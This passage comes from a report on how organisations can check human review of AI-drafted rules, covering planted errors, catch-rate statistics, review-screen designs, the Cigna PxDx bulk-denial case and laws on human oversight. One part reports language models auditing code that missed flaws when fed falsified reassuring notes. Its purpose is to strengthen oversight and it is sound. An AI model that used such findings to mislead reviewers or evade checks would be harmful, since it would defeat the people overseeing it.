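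Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, but reviewers who expect traps probably check more carefully. At an airport, that extra care is part of the purpose. But if an agency plants errors for one month and then stops, its reviewers' catch rate may not stay the same.

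The extra care people take after an obvious failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to spread planted errors over weeks instead of putting them all in one morning's list.

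The ICO's current guidance, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. It also recommends writing down a test's sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in advance.

### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, but chance plays a large part with so few. The 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 58% to 92%. More planted errors narrow it slowly:

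| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Uncertainty about the catch rate makes the share of approved rules that are wrong uncertain too. If 20% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer rejects 5% of the right ones, a catch rate of 58% leaves about 10% of the approved rules wrong, while a catch rate of 92% leaves about 2%. An agency that needed to be sure of staying below 5% couldn't rely on a test in which the reviewer caught 16 out of 20 errors.

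Five well-chosen planted errors are enough to tell a rubber stamp from a good reviewer. A reviewer who catches 5% of wrong rules would catch two or more of the five only about 2% of the time, while one who catches 80% would do so more than 99% of the time. Five errors are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one, and a small office might have to add up its results over a year to do that.

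These intervals account only for chance, and they apply only to the kinds of error in the test. If the 20 planted errors are four each of five kinds, the overall rate could hide that the reviewer missed all four dropped conditions.

Once an organisation knows *h* and *f*, it can estimate how many of the real drafts are wrong. The reviewer's rejection rate *r* on real drafts, counting corrections as rejections, is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and solving for *e* gives:

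*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

If a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong drafts (*h*) and 5% of correct ones (*f*), and rejects 20% of a list overall, then probably (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 20%, of the list is wrong. The calculation doesn't work for a rubber stamp, whose *h* and *f* are equal, because it would divide by zero. Such a reviewer's rejections contain no information about the drafts.

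The estimate becomes unreliable when errors are rare. For the same reviewer, a rejection rate of 6.5% suggests that 2% of drafts are wrong, but the estimate becomes 3.3% if the false-rejection rate is really 4%, and 0.7% if it is 6%. It is probably better then to have a second group of experts thoroughly examine a random sample of the approved rules. This is expensive, but it directly measures the share of approved rules that are wrong and doesn't depend on how realistic the planted errors were.

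### Review time, edits, agreement and later failures

Most organisations don't plant errors, and judge their reviews by whatever their software already records. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a good test of such records, because the researchers knew where the defects were. They followed what participants did in the 71 tasks with hidden defects:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
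|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. A manager who only counted extra checks would have seen them in 92% of the tasks, although participants fixed just 39% of the defects. Many of the checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, neither was likely to expose the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately. In five tasks, participants saw a result that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

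Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more errors. In the capture-the-flag game, people who had to draw routes took about twice as long as those who only read, but weren't clearly more accurate. Review time is more useful for identifying reviews that were too fast to be real. An expert who approves 200 rules in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have compared them with anything.

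Keystroke records could mislead a manager who treats typing as a sign of diligence. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two groups.

A list of the sources a reviewer opened may be more useful than the time they spent on the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts of company results that contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. These rates don't carry over to human reviewers, who can look at the right line and still miss the error. But a reviewer who never opened the regulation can't have noticed that a pressure limit in the rule differs from the regulation's,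 unless they knew it by heart.

Reviewers' own reports are of limited use. Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. The 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than others. If a reviewer's rating drops below its usual level, it could therefore be worth asking why, but ranking reviewers by their ratings would be a mistake.

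An edit is better evidence of a working review than a tick, because it shows that the reviewer engaged with the text. The ICO recommends logging every case in which a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. Someone can later check whether a reason was sound, which they can't do with a tick. But an edit doesn't always improve a rule. One of Srinivasan and Menzies's specialists qualified the rule about changing requirements, and in the final version costs are likely to rise "subject to the scope of the change and existing foundations". The objection was specific, but the new wording doesn't state how large a change has to be, so the rule is hard to apply or to prove wrong. If managers counted edits, reviewers could satisfy them by rewording rules without changing the rules' effect.

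Agreement between reviewers shows whether verdicts depend on who is reviewing, but it has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The two specialists who reviewed the same eight drafts each marked six valid. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on 4.5 drafts on average. Their verdicts matched on four or five, as far as Srinivasan and Menzies describe them. Eight drafts are too few for firm conclusions, but this result gives no sign that the specialists shared a standard.

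High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that a review works, because reviewers can share a blind spot. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) describes a review in which three experts and two language models rated 60 generated claims about brain-scan measurements. Both models rated the clarity of the claims more favourably than the experts did. Someone comparing only the two models might have mistaken their shared leniency for confirmation that the claims were clear. Two officials who learned the same outdated procedure could likewise approve the same wrong rule. Disagreement is perhaps more useful, because it shows which drafts deserve a closer look.

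Failures after deployment are the most convincing evidence that a particular rule was wrong, but they are a poor measure of how well it was reviewed. They come late, and people may not notice them. Claimants may complain when they get too little money but often don't when they get too much, so a rule can apply often without causing complaints and still be wrong. Failures also become rarer as models improve, even if the reviewer is inattentive.

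When an approved rule fails, an agency can look up who approved it, what that person saw and whether the error was visible at the time. If it was, the agency can add the faulty rule to other reviewers' lists as a planted error. The test will be realistic because the model wrote the rule and an expert has already approved it.

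## Which review designs help people find errors?

When planted errors show that a reviewer misses too many wrong rules, an organisation can look for another reviewer, or it can change what the reviewer sees and does. Most of the designs that might help come from other tasks:

| Design | What the reviewer does | Cause of missed errors | What people judged in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Answers before seeing the model's suggestion | Anchoring on the suggestion | Meals, psychiatric patients, writing plans |
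| Explanations | Reads the model's reasons | Checking takes too much effort | Mazes, product reviews, exam questions |
| Concrete cases | Says what should happen in particular cases | General wording hides exceptions | Text patterns, access policies, a game's rules |
| Source links | Compares each clause with the text behind it | The source isn't at hand | Answers to factual questions |
| Second reviewer | Judges the same rule separately | One person's blind spots | Statements about computer science |
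| Another model | Reads a model's arguments, questions or warnings | Too little time or knowledge | Exam questions, statements about computer science |

People judged formal rules only in the tests of concrete cases, and even there they weren't reviewing rules for their own workplace. A design that worked well on mazes or meals is worth trying on rules, with errors planted to test whether it works there too.

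### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare the model's answer with it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

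Each worker used two of six screens. One screen had no AI, and two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. The other three used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance. On the first of these, people answered on their own and could revise after seeing the suggestion. On the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and on the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

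| Screen | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, although they still did much better on those questions with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people were right on about 67% of the other questions with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing apparently also led them to reject some good advice.

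The three forcing screens did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a pause. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the screens they liked and trusted least. An agency that let its reviewers vote on a screen might therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer errors.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias the recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

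*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to rule review, because its 214 participants judged step-by-step plans. An AI system had supposedly planned and drafted five pieces of writing. The researchers had put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. After participants first rated a plan, one group had to pick a step and name the assumption behind it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

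In the abstract, Ghosh and colleagues say that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". It reduced overreliance compared with the what-if questions, but the difference from the "Proceed" button was not significant. In a further analysis that adjusts for participants' traits, the assumptions group did significantly worse than the "Proceed" group. That analysis also reverses the original finding that people did worse on plans with errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. If they did, the adjusted result would favour naming assumptions. The experiment is therefore hard to count as evidence for or against naming assumptions.

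In rule review, the most complete way to judge first is to write the rule oneself, but that would give up the time the model was supposed to save. Deciding a few cases from the source before seeing the draft takes less time. An expert can also list the topics the rules should cover before opening the model's list, which takes a few minutes and is one of the few defences against missing rules. At UWV, the expert could have compared such a list with the eighteen constraints and noticed that none mentioned the second kind of objection.

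The price is stubbornness towards good advice, as with the pathologists who had made their own estimates first.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

The UWV tool's instructions forbade the model to explain its rules. That looks like an obvious flaw, but many explanations would not have helped.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence scores on the other two tasks either.

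People tended to accept the AI's answer more readily when it came with an explanation. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations help under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of finding it themselves and the risk of accepting it unchecked. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking a suggestion quicker and easier relative to working out the answer alone.

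One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, the screen highlighted a path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in smaller ones, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, because readers had to trace every step. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

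People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. The workers who checked emissions figures had only a small and unlikely bonus to motivate them.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument from a comparison of 29 tasks in published studies. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation only described how the AI had reached its answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing each study's results, so the split is weaker evidence than it looks.

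An explanation for a proposed rule is more helpful when the reviewer can check it. For example, a reviewer can verify "The deadline comes from the second sentence of section 4" in seconds. An explanation like "agencies usually set a deadline for returning forms" is unhelpful because it sounds reasonable but gives the reviewer nothing to check.

Few rules can be checked as reliably as the path through the maze. One complete path proves that an exit is reachable, but a rule may still lack a necessary exception even if its deadline is correctly sourced. Wrong paths were also easy to spot because they crossed a wall, whereas a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong rule.

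### Concrete cases

Suppose that, under an agency's manual, a benefit stops if the claimant has not returned the annual form within 28 days of a reminder, unless the claimant was in hospital during that time. A model proposes this rule: "If the claimant has not returned the annual form within 28 days of the reminder, stop the benefit." The rule reads well but omits the hospital exception.

A reviewer could examine three kinds of case. Violating records are past claims in which staff continued a benefit that the draft rule would have stopped, and some of those claimants will have been in hospital. Boundary cases lie on either side of a limit, such as forms that arrive on day 28 and day 29. Counterexamples are cases in which the draft rule gives the wrong result.

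Software can look for possible counterexamples by changing the draft slightly, for instance from "within 28 days" to "in fewer than 28 days", and searching for a case that the two versions treat differently. In this example, the case is a form returned on day 28, and the reviewer's answer eliminates one version. A rule with five conditions needs at least six cases, one that meets every condition and five that each fail a different one.

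Direct evidence supports this design. In Prasad and colleagues' study, judging concrete examples made participants more accurate on several problems. Drawing routes in the capture-the-flag game didn't clearly help, but participants in that task had to find the losing route themselves. Choosing cases that reveal errors is probably the hard part, so it makes sense for software to do as much of it as possible.

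Amazon Web Services offers this kind of review in its Automated Reasoning tool. A model turns a policy document into formal rules, and software generates scenarios that those rules allow. The user says whether each scenario could really occur, and an impossible one points to a wrong or missing rule. The product shows that this kind of review is practical, but it doesn't show how many errors users catch.

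Cases made only from the draft would miss the error in the benefits rule. The draft doesn't mention hospitals, so varying it won't produce a case about a hospital patient. Some cases must come from the manual and from past files.

The cases used to test a rule should also differ from those the model worked from. Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, watched two small groups write rules for recognising online fraud. The group that used ChatGPT gave it example complaints, and the resulting rules fitted those complaints but not others. Both groups could answer questions about a case in a chat window and see the decision their rules implied, which is a simple way to test a rule on new cases. The study had only five participants, who were writing rules rather than reviewing them.

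The main drawback is the time it takes to judge the cases. With six cases for each of 200 rules, reviewers have to make 1,200 judgments, and judging a case can take longer than reading the rule if it requires reading a whole file.

### Links from each clause to its source

A source link connects each clause of a rule to the passage behind it, so officials don't have to search for the passage themselves. With the manual open at the right page, an official can find the missing hospital exception in a minute. Links help officials find errors they can't see in the rule alone, such as an altered number. If the source is an expert's description, as at UWV, the link can lead to the sentence that the model was translating.

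The evidence for this design is indirect. Fok and Weld point out that a passage from a trusted source can let people verify the answer to a factual question. Reviewers can similarly check "within 28 days" against the manual, which either contains that limit or doesn't. But they can't determine whether 28 days is a sensible limit by finding a passage.

Many of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants did not click the link to the passage, and other reviewers may not either, so printing the passage next to the clause is better.

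A passage can also make a clause look better supported than it is. Most clauses in the Kleene audit had a matching passage but added something to it, so the screen should highlight the words in each clause that the passage doesn't support. The software can simply label clauses without any matching passage "no source found".

When a rule omits a condition from the manual, it has no clause to link to that condition, so the software also has to mark every phrase in the manual that isn't linked to a clause. For the benefits rule, it would mark "unless the claimant was in hospital during that time". It would also mark many phrases that don't matter, and the reviewer would have to read them all. If a language model makes the links, some of them will be wrong.

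### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong rules and their misses are statistically independent. Then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong rules get past both reviewers, so together they catch 84%.

Reviewers often share blind spots, which makes a second reviewer less useful. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 wrong rules, and there are 30 that neither can recognise. Each reviewer then misses 10 of the other 70, or one in seven. If those misses are independent, both reviewers miss about one in 49 of the 70 rules, which is between one and two rules. Together they catch about 69 of the 100, so the second reviewer adds 9 rules, compared with 24 if they had no shared blind spots.

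| Wrong rules that neither can recognise | Caught by each | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 84% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, each reviewer already catches everything that either could catch, so the second adds only cost.

A second reviewer also increases the number of correct rules rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct rules and one objection blocks a rule, the pair rejects 19% of them. When reviewers disagree, discussing the rule or asking a third person is probably better than rejecting it automatically.

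Some organisations may prefer to ask for a second opinion only when the first reviewer has doubts. In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to check short statements that software had extracted from computer-science papers, such as "natural language processing uses word segmentation". Each statement went to one of four doctoral researchers, who judged it and asked a colleague if in doubt. If the two couldn't agree, a third decided.

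In one test, the researchers judged 300 statements that had already passed software checks. Their review raised the share of accepted statements that were correct from 73% to 81%, but lowered the share of all correct statements that were accepted from 77% to 42%. These figures imply that the researchers rejected about 65% of the incorrect statements they reviewed and 45% of the correct ones.

The same step had looked much better in a simulation with more statements, where it caught about 80% of the wrong statements and rejected only 10% of the right ones. But Tsaneva and colleagues had reused the verdicts of three senior researchers for the simulation, and the majority vote of those three was also the answer key, so they would naturally score well.

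If reviewers ask for a second opinion only when they are in doubt, the second reviewer can't correct mistakes that the first feels sure about. This is a serious weakness, because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A second reviewer should judge every rule that could do a lot of harm, without seeing the first verdict.

The two reviewers should also have different expertise. A claims official and a lawyer are less likely to miss the same errors than two officials from the same office. Two people could also formalise the same passage independently and compare the results. Scheffers's groups both worked from the Dutch law on fraud, which requires deception, an intention to benefit unlawfully, and getting someone to give something up. One group kept these three elements separate, while the other treated deception as a form of unlawful benefit. Neither group had fraud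 experts, but anyone comparing the two sets of rules would have seen that at least one was wrong.

### Help from another model

A second model is cheaper than a second expert. It can generate arguments against a rule, suggest what to check, or select which rules a person should review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the first two uses on two-choice questions that most people would find hard, covering medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language.

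In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. They gave an answer and a probability on their own, then questioned a language model (GPT-3.5) and could revise their answer. They knew that the model was usually right, and its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

| | Accuracy |
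|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| After, without the arguments | 69% |
| After, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% was not significant. But the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones that matter for catching errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Although all participants made their own judgment first, they still did no better than the model.

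In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer in the conversation. In 40, participants found contradictions in what the model wrote, combined information from several questions, or did both. These strategies work less well when a model is wrong but consistent.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its justification, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

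The lists of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. In the first of two waves, the lists made people slightly but significantly less accurate. One reason may be that experts considered only about 40% of the questions likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people worked without AI answers and also averaged 73%, though two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had AI answers.

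After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from the model. The research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer whenever they could confirm any of the model's claims. A rule reviewer could likewise confirm the 28-day limit and become too confident in the whole rule. It would be better for the reviewer to research "Who is exempt from this deadline?", because the answer could prove the draft wrong.

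A workflow can also use a model to select which items a person checks. In one of Tsaneva and colleagues' workflows, a person judged a statement only if a language model's output differed from the result of the earlier software check. In the simulation, this raised the F1 score from 77% to as much as 82%, while people checked only about one statement in eight.

With real reviewers, the same workflow raised the score from 75% to 79% at best, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a version that accepted Claude's verdict without human review also reached 79%. With the other two models, the human check added at most one point. The model's second opinion therefore seems to have produced nearly all of the improvement. Saving time this way also means that no person sees an error that the software and the model both miss.

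Models that check for errors can rely too much on other software, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* reports 16,572 audits in which language models looked for security flaws in program code, often with notes from an analysis program. The researchers had falsified some of the notes. When notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, some models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

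Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably solve the problem. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy when it was given false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not significant.

This suggests that a model checking a rule should get the draft and its source without reassuring remarks such as "all conditions match the manual". If it needs the results of other checks, it should verify each one separately. Reassurance can also mislead the person who reads the model's report, who may investigate a warning but accept "no problems found" without checking it.

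### One benefits rule on a redesigned screen

On a screen like UWV's, an official would see the rule about the annual form, two statistics and a checkbox. A redesigned screen could reveal the information in stages:

| Stage | What appears | What stays hidden | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manual's sentence and four cases | The draft rule | Decides whether the benefit stops in each case |
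| 2 | The draft, with the manual's words beside each clause and unused words marked | Statistics | Compares the two texts |
| 3 | Cases in which the draft and the official disagree | Statistics | Works out which of them is wrong |
| 4 | Counts and ten random past claims that conflict with the draft | Nothing about past claims | Looks for exceptions and staff mistakes |
| 5 | The possible verdicts | Colleagues' verdicts | Chooses one and gives a short reason |

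The review screen never shows the model's stated confidence. It could help decide which rules need a second reviewer, but showing it here might only lead the official to stop checking.

The four cases in the first stage would be these:

- The form arrives on day 28.
- The form arrives on day 29, and the claimant was at home throughout.
- The form arrives on day 40, and the claimant was in hospital from day 5 to day 35.
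- The form never arrives, and the claimant spent one night in hospital on day 3.

The official and the draft would both continue the benefit in the first case and stop it in the second. In the third case, the official would continue the benefit but the draft would stop it, which exposes the lost exception. The second stage also reveals this error, because no clause uses the manual's words about hospitals.

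The fourth case is harder because the official can't settle it by examining the draft more closely. Read literally, the manual protects someone who spent a single night in hospital and never returned the form, but whoever wrote it may not have intended that.

The last stage therefore needs to let the official approve the rule, change it, reject it or choose "unsure", rather than just tick a checkbox. Every verdict requires one short reason, so that objecting takes no more work than approving. An official who chooses "unsure" also states what is missing, such as a clearer source, more case files or somebody with different expertise. The rule has no effect in the meantime, and staff continue to decide these claims themselves.

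In this example, the official should restore the exception, choose "unsure" and ask the manual's owner about short hospital stays. The corrected rule then goes through the same four cases to check whether the repair introduced a new error.

If the full procedure takes ten minutes per rule, reviewing 200 rules takes more than 33 hours. An agency might reserve it for rules that can stop or reduce a payment, and use only the first two stages for the rest. Before paying for the new screen, the agency should test the combination by giving two similar groups of officials the same set of correct rules and planted errors, with one group using the old screen and the other using the new one. The new screen is worth the extra time only if officials catch more of the errors without rejecting many more of the correct rules.

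## What happens when organisations and laws depend on the reviewer?

When an agency sets a deadline for reviewing proposed rules, it also limits how closely the reviewer can examine each one. Suppose the agency gives one official 300 rules that take ten minutes each to review. The official needs 50 hours, which is more than a working week. If the agency wants the verdicts by the end of an eight-hour day, the official has 96 seconds per rule, without breaks.

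An official with 96 seconds can read a rule, but can't also look up the regulation behind it and open ten past claims. Kaufman and Murali's participants took about two minutes on average to catch a wrong assertion that was only one line of code.

The official could instead review 48 rules properly and leave 252 unread. That may be a better use of the day, particularly if the 48 include the rules that can stop a payment. But the official can do this honestly only if the form allows the other 252 to be marked as unreviewed. If the form offers only "approve" and "reject", the agency's records will probably show 300 reviewed rules.

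Paperwork can have a similar effect. Suppose approving a rule takes one click and rejecting it requires a 15-minute form. If 30 of the 300 rules are wrong, an official who rejected them all would spend seven and a half hours of the eight-hour day on forms. Written reasons are useful, but a form that only objectors must fill in discourages objections, as the extra typing did in the experiment with emissions figures.

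A reviewer also needs the power to stop a rule. If the launch date is fixed and a project manager can overrule every objection, the agency may put wrong rules into effect even if the reviewer catches all of them. Such a reviewer would get full marks on a test with planted errors, even though the review protects nobody from the wrong rules.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on denied claims in bulk. No language model was involved. The doctors were signing the outputs of a rule system that Cigna had created more than a decade earlier, and they weren't reviewing its rules.

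A former paediatrician, Alan Muney, and his team had drawn up a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged it for denial if the procedure didn't match the diagnosis. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the flagged claims to its medical directors, the doctors it employs for such reviews. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

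According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

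A conventional review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had previously paid those claims without review. Bulk signing made it cheap to refuse them. Cigna saw this as an alternative to paying the claims automatically, not to reviewing each one carefully, which Muney told ProPublica would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

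Doctors who reviewed cases individually could face pressure too. PNHP, a US physicians' organisation, republished the account of Day, a Cigna medical director, who said the company might fire her if she didn't work faster. Nurses had flagged the cases she reviewed, and she said the files increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials.

One of the claims denied through the PxDx system was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5%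 of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews come after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. The company didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. It later said that only "a small subset" of services go through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

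If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have judged the individual claims. The investigation has no figure for how many denials were wrong. A good list might be right nearly every time, and Muney maintains that Cigna's list identified claims the company was entitled to refuse. But doctors signing at that speed couldn't have corrected the list where it was wrong.

The closest parallel to rule review happened in 2014, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid every claim for this test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. This decision mattered far more than any one of the signatures that followed, but the law requiring a doctor's review applied to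 the signatures rather than to the decision.

### What the courts have decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could go ahead. In such a ruling, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the order contains no finding that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per insurance claim.

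The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected that reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which contradicted the plain language of the plans. He added that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as alleged, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

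The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna had submitted evidence that their denials didn't come from that system, and they had none to the contrary. According to Courthouse News, some of the other plaintiffs could continue under California's unfair-competition law.

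In August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) showed that they were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action in Connecticut was at a similar stage. The courts have decided that a signature alone may not count as a doctor's decision, but they have not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

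### Laws about decisions and laws about rules

Most laws on human review are about decisions that affect a particular person. Someone who approves a rule makes no such decision, although the rule may later determine thousands of them. The main provisions in the EU, the UK and California compare as follows:

| Provision | Does it cover approving a rule? | Does it require evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
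|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, if a high-risk system proposes the rule | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no test |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No, only decisions about a person | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No, only decisions about a person | No |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1367.01(e) | No, only denials and changes of care | No, but the reviewer must be licensed and competent |
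| California Health and Safety Code, section 1363.5 | Yes, for health plans' criteria | No, but the plan must evaluate the criteria every year |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | No, only decisions about a person | No |

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of July 2026) requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

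Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Flawed recommendations misled physicians in the ChatGPT trial even though all of them had taken a course on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that Article 14 puts the duty on the companies that provide the systems, although the context in which people work also contributes to the bias. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but an agency using the system can still demand 300 verdicts in a day. Article 26 does require the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That support arguably includes enough time, but the article doesn't specify how much.

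Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require this for a benefits rule, even one that affects far more people than a single identification does.

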